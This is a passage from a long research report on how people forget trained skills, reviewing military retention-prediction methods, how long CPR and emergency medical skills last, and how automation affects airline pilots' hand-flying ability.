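The result depends heavily on what the rater counts as one task. Savick asked five instructors to rate the operation of a rocket launcher's computer, which mostly involves pressing keys and typing numbers. More than half of the individual actions scored about 180 or higher, which predicts that all trained soldiers will remember them for over a year. But when the instructors rated the whole start-up procedure, which has more than 70 of these actions, it scored only 48. The difficulty is remembering which key to press next, which a rater will miss by scoring each action separately. Savick recommended showing prompts on the screen to guide soldiers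 through the sequence.

### How accurate were the predictions?

The researchers set the points using pass rates on infantry and basic training tasks that soldiers had repeated about two months after training. The points explained 79% of the variation in pass rates between tasks, but a good match was likely because the researchers had chosen the values that best fitted those same results. They then calculated the correlation between the method's predictions and the artillery soldiers' pass rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that predicted and actual pass rates rose and fell together perfectly.

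| Retest | Correlation | Average predicted pass rate | Average actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, about 2 months | 0.91 | 71% | 75% |
| Second, about 4 months | 0.61 | 53% | 60% |
| Third, about 6 months | 0.71 | 41% | 79% |

The method was good at picking out the tasks soldiers would find hardest to retain, especially at two months. It was much worse at predicting how many would pass after six months. The actual pass rate rose between the second and third retests, which forgetting cannot explain. Some soldiers had practised in the meantime, and some had taken earlier retests. The six-month results therefore cannot show whether the formula has the right rate of forgetting.

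Rose and colleagues called this a true test of the method because they had not used the artillery tasks to develop it, but they also describe adjusting the formula to fit the artillery soldiers' first two retests. Later they added the question about time limits, because too many soldiers were failing timed tasks, and recalculated the points with the artillery tasks included. The final version therefore drew on the results they present as evidence for it. A fair test would need new tasks and soldiers who had not practised.

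A simpler measure predicted retention almost as well as the questionnaire. The share of soldiers who could do a task at their first attempt, before the project trained them, correlated with the pass rates at the three retests at 0.80, 0.64 and 0.75. The first correlation is lower than the questionnaire's, but the other two are slightly higher. A trainer who records what trainees find difficult at the start therefore has a good idea of what they will forget.

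Stothard and Nicholson considered the User's Decision Aid the only usable method of predicting retention available in 2001, but thought it unreliable. They noted that only one study had compared its predictions with soldiers' performance. They also objected that it leaves out how well people learned the task. The formula assumes that everyone can do the task at the start, and gives the same prediction for a crew that has done a drill correctly once as for one that has done it fifty times.

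This second objection is reasonable, since earlier research strongly linked how well people retain a skill to how well they first learned it, but the artillery trial gives it only limited support. Soldiers who received extra training did better at the first retest, and the advantage had disappeared by the second.

### Do digital skills fade faster?

Many army officers believe that soldiers quickly forget how to use digital equipment. Goodwin and colleagues tested this with FBCB2, a computer system used in vehicles and command posts to track vehicles on a map and exchange information. They tested 54 infantry captains at the end of a two-day course and again eight weeks later, with no practice in between.

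The captains scored 72% on the practical test after the course, and their performance fell by 10% over the eight weeks. Performance did not fall significantly on most of the 13 tasks, but it fell by between 19% and 24% on three. The captains' errors suggested that the system gave them too few memory cues and that they paid too little attention to its details. Something similar happened to the artillery soldiers, although their equipment was very different.

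The small average loss may not apply to beginners, because most of the captains had already used the system in combat. Their written test scores did not fall, but they had answered only 40% of the questions correctly at first and so had less to forget. Another 23 captains took only the first test, though their combat experience was similar to that of the captains who returned.

Earlier studies of digital systems gave conflicting results. In one experiment that Goodwin and colleagues describe, soldiers learned to send text reports and draw map overlays on an older vehicle system. After 30 days, the number who still counted as skilled had fallen by 23% for reports and 52% for overlays. In another study, 21 intelligence personnel showed 90% proficiency two months after learning a different system.

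Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. The first experiment counted soldiers as skilled at overlays if they completed three of the four overlay tasks, so a soldier who slipped from three tasks to two no longer counted as skilled. A similar mistake would have lowered the captains' average score much less. Skill on a digital system therefore does not seem to have its own decay rate, and the individual tasks matter more.

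### Newer ways to predict forgetting

The US Navy later adapted the Army's questions for its own training. Sayala, Carey and Stoloff (2010), in *Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training*, asked panels of senior training staff to rate 99 skills from three kinds of technical job. The panels also judged how likely sailors were to lose each skill if they did not use it. They generally expected skills with low scores on the Army's scale to fade within six months, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.70.

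However, the same people supplied both ratings, and nobody tested any sailors. The result shows that the Army's questions match experienced trainers' beliefs about forgetting, but those beliefs could be wrong. Sayala and colleagues recommended measuring sailors' performance next.

Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark describe a different approach, the Predictive Performance Equation, which starts from people's practice history. Researchers at the US Air Force developed it over about a decade. It relies on three findings about memory: performance improves with practice, it declines as time passes, and people remember more when they spread their practice out. The researchers have validated the equation on tasks ranging from learning pairs of items in a laboratory to medical skills training.

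The equation takes account of how much people have practised, so it deals with the main weakness that Stothard and Nicholson saw in the Army's method. It could help a trainer decide when a crew needs its next session. But none of its three principles concerns the content of the task, so the trainer would still have to go through the procedure step by step to find the safety check the crew is likely to leave out.

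## How long do people keep CPR and other emergency medical skills?

Researchers can measure forgetting more directly in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) than in most emergency procedures, because training manikins can record every chest compression. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), the training section of its resuscitation guidelines, warns that CPR skills often decay within three months of a course.

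### What a manikin measures

A rescuer giving CPR normally gives two breaths after every 30 chest compressions. Sensors in a training manikin record the depth and rate of compressions, the position of the hands, and whether the rescuer lets the chest rise fully after each compression, which allows the heart to refill with blood. The usual targets for an adult are a depth of 50 to 60 millimetres and a rate of 100 to 120 compressions a minute. An observer with a checklist usually scores the other steps, such as checking for danger, calling an ambulance and opening the airway, and the order in which the rescuer does them.

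An overall score can hide a weakness in one part of the skill. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) tested 43 Brazilian medical students on a manikin that combined depth, rate, release and hand position into one percentage. At the end of the six-month trial, the median overall score was 98%, but the median student pushed to the right depth on only about 77% of compressions.

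Scores also depend on whether people get feedback while they work. In the students' first session, the median score was 60% without feedback and 95% with a screen showing how they were doing. Some of that gain may have come from repetition, since the attempt with the screen came second. Only three of the 43 students had ever used a feedback device on a real patient, so the lower score was probably a better guide to how most of them would perform in an emergency.

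### Scores over the first year

For *CPR Memory and Skill Degradation Among Non-Allied Healthcare Professionals*, Hunt, Griffin and colleagues (2024) gave a three-hour course to 400 school employees in the US state of Georgia, most of them teachers. None reported having held a CPR certificate before. The researchers randomly chose a quarter of them to return after three months, and others after six, nine or twelve.

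| Average score | After the course | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam | 94% | 88% | 79% | 69% | 57% |
| Adult CPR | 95% | 88% | 78% | 68% | 52% |
| Adult choking | 94% | 89% | 86% | 77% | 71% |
| Using a defibrillator | 93% | 91% | 77% | 70% | 66% |
| First aid | 94% | 88% | 81% | 65% | 43% |

If the adult CPR score fell steadily between the three-month and six-month tests, it dropped below the 84% pass mark a little after four months. The certificate is valid for two years, so the average employee would be certified for almost 20 months while performing below that mark.

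Percentages are more informative than effect sizes for these losses, because almost everyone scored around 95% on the day of the course. Adult CPR scores fell by 43 points, and the standard deviation after the course was only 3.4 points. That gives an effect size of nearly −13, far larger than the pooled estimate of about one standard deviation a year.

The exact percentages are also open to doubt. Hunt and colleagues describe separate groups returning at different times but analyse the scores as repeated tests of the same people. If the same people came back every three months, each test gave them some practice, and their scores would have fallen further after a year without any. The paper also gives two different averages, 94% and 91%, for the first written exam. The steep fall in written scores is unusual. In *Traditional versus blended CPR training program*, a randomised trial of two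 kinds of course, knowledge of CPR fell slightly by six months and then stayed steady until twelve.

For gaps longer than a year, the best evidence comes from people paid to give first aid at work. Anderson, Gaetz and Statz (2012), in *CPR Skill Retention of First Aid Attendants within the Workplace*, tested 244 of them at large employers in British Columbia, Canada. Each first aider walked into a room and found a manikin on the floor with a frayed electrical cord across its chest. The table shows the share who carried out each of several steps, by time since their last training.

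| Step | Up to 1 month | 6 to 12 months | 3 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made sure there was no danger | 63% | 60% | 32% |
| Had someone call an ambulance | 71% | 72% | 56% |
| Opened the airway correctly | 33% | 40% | 20% |
| Put hands in the right place | 67% | 55% | 32% |
| Gave the right number of compressions in the first cycle | 67% | 41% | 24% |

Within a month of training, more than a third of the first aiders did not deal with the electrical cord, and two thirds did not open the airway correctly. They are unlikely to have forgotten these steps so soon, so many of them had probably never learned them properly.

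Each column contains different people, so the table does not show how any one group declined, and the first and last columns have fewer than 25 people each. Time since training explained about 4% of the variation in overall scores, while the number of times people had renewed their certificates explained about 15%. Those who had renewed seven or more times scored highest. Repetition may help people retain the skill for longer, but people who keep renewing may also care more about first aid.

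Anderson and colleagues also describe an older study of 124 workplace first aiders whose performance fell by half within two months. After three years, only 2.4% could still give effective CPR. Of the Dutch medical students, 2% passed both parts of a retest after a year. Together, these results make it hard to defend a two-year certificate as evidence of current skill, but they do not identify a safe interval. *Crossing life-saving thresholds*, a 2026 school study, notes that earlier research shows no clear point at which decline begins, although some of it suggests three to six months.

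### Which parts of CPR fade

CPR combines separate steps, which people tend to forget sooner, with the more continuous skill of compressing the chest. The largest set of results fits this pattern fairly well. *Supplementary dataset to self-learning training compared with instructor-led training* compares how 1,174 people performed just after a basic life support course and six months later. Among the 521 who had learned from an instructor, 32% got worse at opening the airway and 12% got better, while 23% stopped giving 30 compressions to two breaths and 4% started. Compression depth showed no such decline, as slightly more people moved into the target range (20%) than out of it (16%).

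Results for hand position are less consistent. It changed little overall in that dataset, but in *Basic Life-Support Learning in Undergraduate Students of Sports Sciences*, which followed 23 students for eight months after a two-and-a-half-hour session, the average share of compressions with correct hand position fell from 98% to 77%. The students also got worse at opening the airway and checking for breathing, although the overall quality of their CPR held up.

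A manikin that scores only compressions would miss much of what people forget. Someone who can still do good compressions may forget to check whether the patient is breathing, which is how a rescuer recognises that CPR is needed.

### Practice every month or once a year?

*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) is the most direct test of how often people need to practise. It randomly assigned 167 people to practise every one, three, six or twelve months for a year. At each session they gave two minutes of CPR while a screen showed their performance and a coach advised them. They repeated this until they had made three attempts or reached a standard called Excellent CPR, which required at least 90% of their compressions to have the right depth, rate and release.

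The last column below is a rough calculation, assuming that people used all three attempts every time.

| Practice | Reached Excellent CPR at 12 months | Maximum practice in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 58% | About 72 minutes |
| Every 3 months | 26% | About 24 minutes |
| Every 6 months | 21% | About 12 minutes |
| Every 12 months | 15% | About 6 minutes |

Monthly practice clearly beat each of the other three schedules. The differences among those three are much less certain, because with about 40 people in each group, a gap between 26% and 15% could easily arise by chance. Even in the monthly group, 42% did not reach the standard at the end of the year, though the standard was so strict that someone with 89% of compressions on target would fail.

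People on the monthly schedule practised more often, but they also practised more in total and more recently before the final test. The trial cannot separate these effects, so it does not show that twelve short sessions work better than one 72-minute session. The American Heart Association, which describes the participants as nurses, also notes that attendance fell as sessions became more frequent. If mainly the keenest nurses kept coming every month, the trial would overstate the benefit of monthly practice.

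Silva and colleagues compared three-month and six-month practice and found no difference, with a median overall score of 98% in both groups. This agrees with the small gap between those schedules in the 2019 trial, but it is weak evidence that six months is soon enough. The study lasted only six months, and scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference to appear. The students were also hardly out of practice, since they had typically given CPR to real patients two or three times in the six months before the study.

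A more recent trial tested monthly practice of a whole resuscitation, including teamwork and defibrillator use. In *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training*, Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 35 German ambulance staff to one of two schedules. One group had about two hours of initial training and then a 10 to 15 minute session every four weeks, perhaps four or five hours in total over the year. The other group had a single full day of training.

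A year later, experts scored videos of the teams from 1 to 5 without knowing which group they were watching. The monthly group's average had risen from 3.7 to 4.7, and the annual group's from 3.8 to 4.2. The difference was largest for skills such as leadership and communication (4.8 against 3.9). The monthly group also began CPR sooner, after an average of 13 seconds compared with 18.

However, the final test used the same standardised scenario as the monthly sessions. The monthly group had rehearsed it about a dozen times, while the annual group had only been tested on it at the start of the study. Part of the monthly group's advantage may therefore come from knowing the scenario, and a new one would have been a fairer test. The two groups felt about equally confident at the end, so asking staff how ready they felt would not have revealed who had practised more.

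Refreshers can also teach what people did not fully learn in the first course. *Basic neonatal resuscitation* followed primary health care workers in Port Harcourt, Nigeria, who had learned to revive newborn babies. Their knowledge and skills were below standard after six months, but a second course raised their scores above their level after the first. The midwives and nurses reached the minimum standard only after the second course. The assessors knew whether the workers had just been trained, which may have exaggerated the improvement.

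### What reviews and guidelines recommend

Reviews of this research are less favourable than the 2019 trial might suggest. *Improving skills retention after advanced structured resuscitation training* (Au and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 16 randomised trials with 1,192 healthcare professionals, mostly trainees or beginners. It found that booster sessions, brief refreshers after a main course, did little for long-term retention. But most of the trials that tested boosters were too small to detect a moderate benefit, so this is only weak evidence that boosters don't work.

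*Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (Lee, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of professionals and the public and concluded that people generally retained more when they spread their training out. But only about three of those studies tested training schedules or repeated training. The rest compared things such as video lessons, peer teaching and feedback devices. Lee also found the studies too different to pool and rated only three as having a low risk of bias.

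More practice does not always help. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of research on retraining professionals in CPR for children, mentions a study that offered unlimited refreshers and found no lasting improvement. Offering refreshers may do little if people do not use them or if nobody corrects their mistakes.

Current guidelines recommend refreshers but do not settle on an interval. The American Heart Association notes that traditional courses retrain people every one to two years. In 2025 it gave its strongest class of recommendation to adding booster sessions to such courses, based largely on seven randomised trials that compared boosters every one to six months with none. In one of these trials, 15-minute sessions every two, three or six months led to faster compressions and defibrillation. The association still lists the best training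 frequency for different groups as an open question, and it found no studies of boosters for its advanced courses in adult or child resuscitation.

Resuscitation Council UK's *Education Guidelines* likewise recommend spaced learning, which splits training into several sessions instead of one block. *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science* (Greif, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the evidence review that guideline writers draw on, lists spaced learning among the topics it left out. The last full review of spaced learning was in 2020, with a smaller update in 2022.

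### An airway skill that lasted a year

Some emergency medical skills seem to fade more slowly. When a patient cannot breathe and doctors cannot get air in through the mouth or nose, they may have to cut through the front of the neck into the windpipe, a procedure called a cricothyroidotomy. In one experiment, 38 fully qualified anaesthetists faced this emergency in a realistic simulation, received feedback and a lesson, and then repeated the scenario. Half returned after six months and half after a year, with no teaching in between.

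Both groups still performed better than they had before the lesson, with no significant difference between them. Average times for the procedure were 103 and 107 seconds. Two experts rated the videos in random order without knowing which attempt they were watching, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the result.

Beginners did far worse in *Retention of En Route Cricothyroidotomy Skills in Novice Providers* (Kraemer, Lopreiato and colleagues, 2024), which trained 89 novices to perform the procedure in a simulated medical helicopter. To pass, they had to complete at least nine of ten steps within 40 seconds. Only 7 of the 22 who returned after six months passed, and 2 of the 14 who returned after a year. In a third group, 6 of 10 passed two years after the original training, having taken a brief refresher several months before the test.

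Experience is one likely reason for the difference. Anaesthetists regularly manage patients' airways, so they keep using much of the knowledge behind the procedure even if they never make the incision. The novices had little related practice to help them retain the skill.

The scoring may matter just as much. The anaesthetists had only to beat their own performance before the lesson, which they could do even after losing some of what they had learned. The novices had to meet a demanding standard that they had all recently reached. After a year, the typical novice still completed eight of the ten steps, but took 50 seconds instead of 28. That is a moderate loss on average, but the share of novices who met the standard fell from all of them to one in seven. The experiment with anaesthetists was also small, with about 19 people at each interval, so it could easily have missed a decline between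 six months and a year.

The result is still good evidence that a single well-run session can benefit experienced specialists for a year, but it would be risky to assume the same for a soldier or teacher who learns the procedure from scratch.

### Does refresher training save lives?

Nearly all of these studies measure performance on a manikin. The American Heart Association acknowledges that almost none of the research behind its training recommendations measured patient outcomes. Good compressions should help someone whose heart has stopped, but a manikin test leaves out much of a real emergency, including the distress of bystanders and the difficulty of recognising a cardiac arrest. A rescuer who scores well on the test may still hesitate when treating a real patient.

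The most direct evidence for refreshers comes from the care of newborn babies. The American Heart Association describes an observational study in which staff began weekly booster sessions of three to five minutes, after which their clinical performance improved and infant mortality fell. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so other changes in care could have contributed to the fall in deaths.

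Moll and colleagues describe a study of 157 real resuscitations at four Danish hospitals. Teams paused compressions for less time if their leader had trained in a simulator within the previous six months. The leader's years of experience made no measurable difference. This connects recent training with better treatment of real patients, though not with survival. Leaders who make time for training may also be better in other ways.

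Paramedics' recent experience with real patients appears to be linked to patient survival. In *Paramedic Exposure to Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Resuscitation Is Associated With Patient Survival* (2016), Dyson, Bray and colleagues examined ambulance records from Victoria, Australia, between 2003 and 2012. They counted how many resuscitations paramedics had attended in the three years before each case, and adjusted for other known influences on survival. Patients were more likely to survive if their paramedics had treated more cardiac arrests in those three years, but the paramedics' years of experience made no difference.

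According to the American Heart Association, patients were more likely to survive if their team had recently treated more than six cardiac arrests than if it had treated fewer, and survival appeared to keep rising with further cases. Survival was also lower for teams that had gone six months without treating a cardiac arrest than for those that had treated one within the past month. This is consistent with skill decay, but teams may learn things from real cases that they cannot learn on a manikin, so the finding does not prove that a refresher would make up for a lack of real cases.

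Greif and colleagues suggest that ambulance services monitor how often their staff attend resuscitations and try to include someone with recent experience in every team. They call this a weak recommendation based on very low-certainty evidence.

The American Heart Association cites seven observational hospital studies of 1,507 patients, who were more likely to survive to hospital discharge or to 30 days if at least one member of the resuscitation team had taken an advanced course. These studies compared people who had taken a course with people who had not, so they provide little evidence on how often to repeat it. Most of the studies are from before 2010, and the hospitals or patients may have differed in other ways.

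A randomised trial could test whether more frequent practice improves survival, but it would have to be very large. If monthly rather than annual training raised survival from 10% to 12%, researchers would need about 7,800 cardiac arrest patients, split equally between the two schedules, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need still more if they assigned whole ambulance services to each schedule, because patients treated by the same service tend to have similar outcomes. By comparison, the 2019 trial of practice intervals tested 167 people on a manikin.

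## What happens to pilots' flying skills when automation does most of the flying?

Paramedics get out of practice at resuscitation because cardiac arrests are rare. Airline pilots may fly every week and still handle the aircraft very little, because automatic systems do most of the flying.

The autopilot moves the controls that make the aircraft turn, climb and descend, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates what the pilot should do with the controls and shows this as a cue on the display, which the pilot can follow by hand when the autopilot is off. The flight management computer takes over navigation. The crew enters the whole route before departure, and the computer then tracks the aircraft's position, calculates distances, times and fuel, and directs the aircraft to each point in turn.

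With the autopilot and flight director off, pilots fly on "raw data". They read speed, altitude and heading from the basic instruments and decide for themselves how to move the controls. When automation does this work, pilots can lose practice at handling the aircraft and at the mental work of knowing where it is, what comes next and whether the instruments make sense. Bainbridge warned of the same problem in plant operators.

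### Four months without flying

An early experiment measured how much of each kind of skill people lose. Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer published it in a journal as *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971), but *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972) gives more detail from the original 1960 report. Twenty-six male undergraduates had four hours of classes and then five or ten 50-minute sessions in an early flight simulator. They returned about four months later.

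The table shows how many more procedural mistakes the students made after the gap, as a percentage of all possible mistakes.

| Type of procedure | After 5 sessions | After 10 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Done without having to fly at the same time | 28.2 | 20.9 |
| Done while flying | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Emergency, with no warning | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| All procedures | 20.1 | 16.5 |

The students kept control of the aircraft much better. Those with ten sessions got significantly worse only at holding airspeed, while those with five also got worse at holding altitude and bank angle. None of these losses was large enough to matter operationally, and the students regained the lost skill within two to four sessions. Extra training did not clearly slow the loss of most skills, but the students who had it performed better before and after the gap.

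These students were beginners who stopped completely, whereas airline pilots have thousands of hours of experience and keep flying. Pilots can also switch off the automation for practice, and their job includes checking what it does, so their skills might last much longer.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The seven captains and nine first officers (second pilots) averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had trained to fly on raw data, without the flight director's guidance, but only two still practised this even sometimes. Eleven at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

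The pilots spent about five hours in a simulator, flying into an airport that most had never visited. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions. The researchers counted a deviation if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

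| Deviation | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, on arrival | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude, on arrival | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Speed, on approach | Not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Speed, in missed approach | Not tested | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' hand-flying skills were largely intact, though rusty. The missed approach was an exception: pilots flying on raw data, without the flight director, missed more than a third of their assigned speeds. (In the paper's text, the higher miss rate is for flying with the flight director, but the table shows the opposite.) Several things change at once during a missed approach, so pilots who cope well in steady flight may have little attention to spare.

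The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. They used radio beacons, which all 16 had trained on and none still practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one flew to it without difficulty, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. They made their mistakes in the rest of the procedure. Four pilots failed to descend to altitudes they had just read from the chart and said aloud. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the task without any of these errors.

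### False instrument readings

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally alerts the crew to instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter in front of the pilot failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. Six followed a faulty heading indicator off course.

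In the third failure, which resembled the one on Air France 447, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the readings until they triggered the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings, and the rest had between four and 13. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added power.

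Fifteen pilots did work out what was wrong, although some may have done so only after several warnings. Failure to recognise the fault therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A pilot who knows that the airspeed reading is false still has to find a safe combination of nose angle and engine power without it.

Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. With groups this small, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Experiments with unannounced failures have examined this possibility more directly.

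### Does a wandering mind lose the skill?

During normal flight, a researcher asked the pilots every two minutes or so whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on raw data.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (a correlation of 0.76) and made more navigation errors (0.56). Mind-wandering had no significant link with their hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose the mental skills they would need without it.

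That explanation is plausible, but the study measured attention during one day in a simulator, not over a career. Tired or less able pilots might both lose attention more often and handle a failure worse. With a sample of only 16, the true value behind the correlation of 0.76 could also plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the correlation of 0.56 could reflect almost no relationship. To test the idea properly, researchers could train some pilots to follow the automation more actively and see whether they keep their skills longer than others.

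### Was it skill decay?

These pilots had not taken the same test when they were newly trained, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. Some may never have been good at sorting out false readings. The navigation task may also have been harder than the hand-flying one. None of the pilots practised with beacons, so the researchers could not check whether practice helped. A comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon would have shown whether the errors were unusual.

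The percentages are also rough. Six of 16 pilots is 38%, but the true share among similar pilots could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The disabled alerts and the unhelpful second pilot probably made the failures harder to handle than on a normal flight. On the other hand, the pilots were volunteers, and people who doubt their own flying may be less likely to volunteer.

Some later papers draw conclusions that this research can't support. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models people's dependence on AI, calculates a forgetting rate of 0.002 a month from a finding, credited to Casner and Schooler, that 38% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks. A monthly rate can't be calculated from one round of tests, and Casner and Schooler's separate paper on mind-wandering doesn't add a second round because it used the same simulator sessions (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*).

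Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, credits Casner and colleagues with a 30% decline in mental skills over four months, a figure that does not appear in their paper. Leonidov uses an exponential formula, in which skill falls by the same proportion each month:

skill after t months = starting skill × e^(−λt)

A 30% loss in four months gives a forgetting rate (λ) of about 0.09 a month. At that rate, a pilot would drop below Leonidov's minimum of 80% after two and a half months. The two models differ, but this rate is about 45 times as high as 0.002. An airline should not base its training schedule on either rate.

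The evidence that mental skills decay faster than handling skills is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of decay. The undergraduates, who did have a baseline, showed a similar pattern. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) also estimates that people lose half of a mental skill in about 48 days and half of a physical one in about 106, but those figures come from the 1998 meta-analysis, whose data came mostly from artificial tasks.

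### Pilots who fly by hand more often

If lack of practice causes the problem, pilots who have recently flown by hand should perform better. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested this with 66 Boeing 737 pilots who had just passed a licence check. They flew a simulated approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then had to abandon the landing. An examiner judged 78% to have desirable handling skills and 22% to be weaker but tolerable.

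Total flying hours had no significant link with performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier airspeed. The correlation between the number of these approaches and airspeed variation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences in airspeed control between pilots. Airspeed was also the only aspect of control that declined in both groups of undergraduates, so it may be the part of an otherwise durable skill most prone to decay.

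Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than hand-flying over a whole career, but the evidence for that comparison is less clear. Twelve measures were significantly linked to recent practice and six to career-long hand-flying. However, the published p-values imply that Ebbatson used a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for career experience. Under the stricter test, only about five of the twelve links would remain significant, including the one with steady airspeed. None of the six career links involved how accurately the aircraft flew.

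Better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* describes a vicious circle in which pilots who get little practice lose confidence, rely more on automation and then practise even less. A correlation between hand flying and skill could therefore arise because practice improves skill, because skilled pilots practise more, or both.

Comparing long-haul and short-haul pilots partly avoids this problem, because their routes largely determine how often they land. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline selected nearly all of them at random and scheduled the test as part of their work. When the autopilot and flight director failed before landing, seven captains and two first officers exceeded the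 licensing limits.

However, the captains were about 20 years older and had left flight school 20 years earlier. The first officers had also practised hand-flying in their latest simulator training, while the captains' sessions had concentrated more on decisions. A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), separated some of these factors by testing 126 pilots in four groups. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the details of the groups:

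| Group | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and the type of flying predicted accuracy better than anything else the researchers measured. Age is an unlikely explanation, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers. But the difference in aircraft may have affected the results, as Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge. Every long-haul pilot flew an Airbus A340 and every short-haul pilot flew an A320. The A340 is more than four times as heavy, though Airbus designed the two to handle alike.

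These studies and *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) make it harder to call hand-flying "largely intact". *Diminishing Skills?* found that airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres on raw data below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence. About three quarters of the 30 pilots had said they practised these skills often, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The findings may differ from those of Casner and colleagues partly because of scoring, since a pilot can fall short of an examiner's standard without straying by 10 knots or 300 feet. On the available evidence, most airline pilots can still control the aircraft by hand, but those with little recent practice do it less precisely.

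More recent evidence from airlines also suggests skill decay but is harder to interpret. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that at one large airline, 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively and repeatedly after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Their skills may have faded, or training may never have corrected the habit, and there is no earlier data on the same pilots to show which.

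Leonidov counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control in flight. In 41 of them, reports cited poor hand-flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. Because the count combines these factors, it does not show how many cases involved skill decay.

### What regulators ask of airlines

US rules reflect the idea that some flying skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues explain that a pilot without passengers may fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but may not fly on instruments after a gap of more than six months. These limits depend on how recently someone has flown, so they do little to show whether a busy airline pilot has been relying on the autopilot.

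Regulators mostly rely on recommendations to encourage hand-flying. Leonidov describes a 2013 bulletin in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency advised airlines to include hand-flying in every pilot's regular training and to encourage it on ordinary flights where practical. The same year, the FAA told US airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand and to train them in switching between automatic and manual flight. In 2017 it went further, recommending that airlines allow and encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical.

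FAA guidance also covers the mental side of flying. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, which presents aviation as an example for surgeons, the FAA wants pilots to keep checking whether the automation's output is reasonable. This guidance addresses the weaknesses that Casner and colleagues found more directly than advice to switch off the autopilot does.

Airline pilots must pass checks, usually at least once a year, and since 2019 they have also had to train in preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft ends up at a dangerous angle or speed. But Leonidov found no general requirement to practise hand-flying between annual checks, and the checks often include only a short period of it. A pilot can therefore meet every requirement with very little hand-flying practice during the year.

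*ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports the findings of a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The group found that many pilots depend too much on automation and have weak hand-flying skills, and that training and guidance have not kept up with the technology. The main US pilots' union wants its members to fly by hand regularly, according to Flying's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*.

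### The case against more hand-flying

Practising hand-flying on a passenger flight exposes passengers to the pilot's mistakes. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport in England by hand in fine weather. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director gave them no cue to descend and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. They then turned off the flight director. The pilot let the speed fall too far and had to raise the nose steeply before landing, and the tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators found no fault with the aircraft and considered the pilot's poor hand-flying a significant factor.

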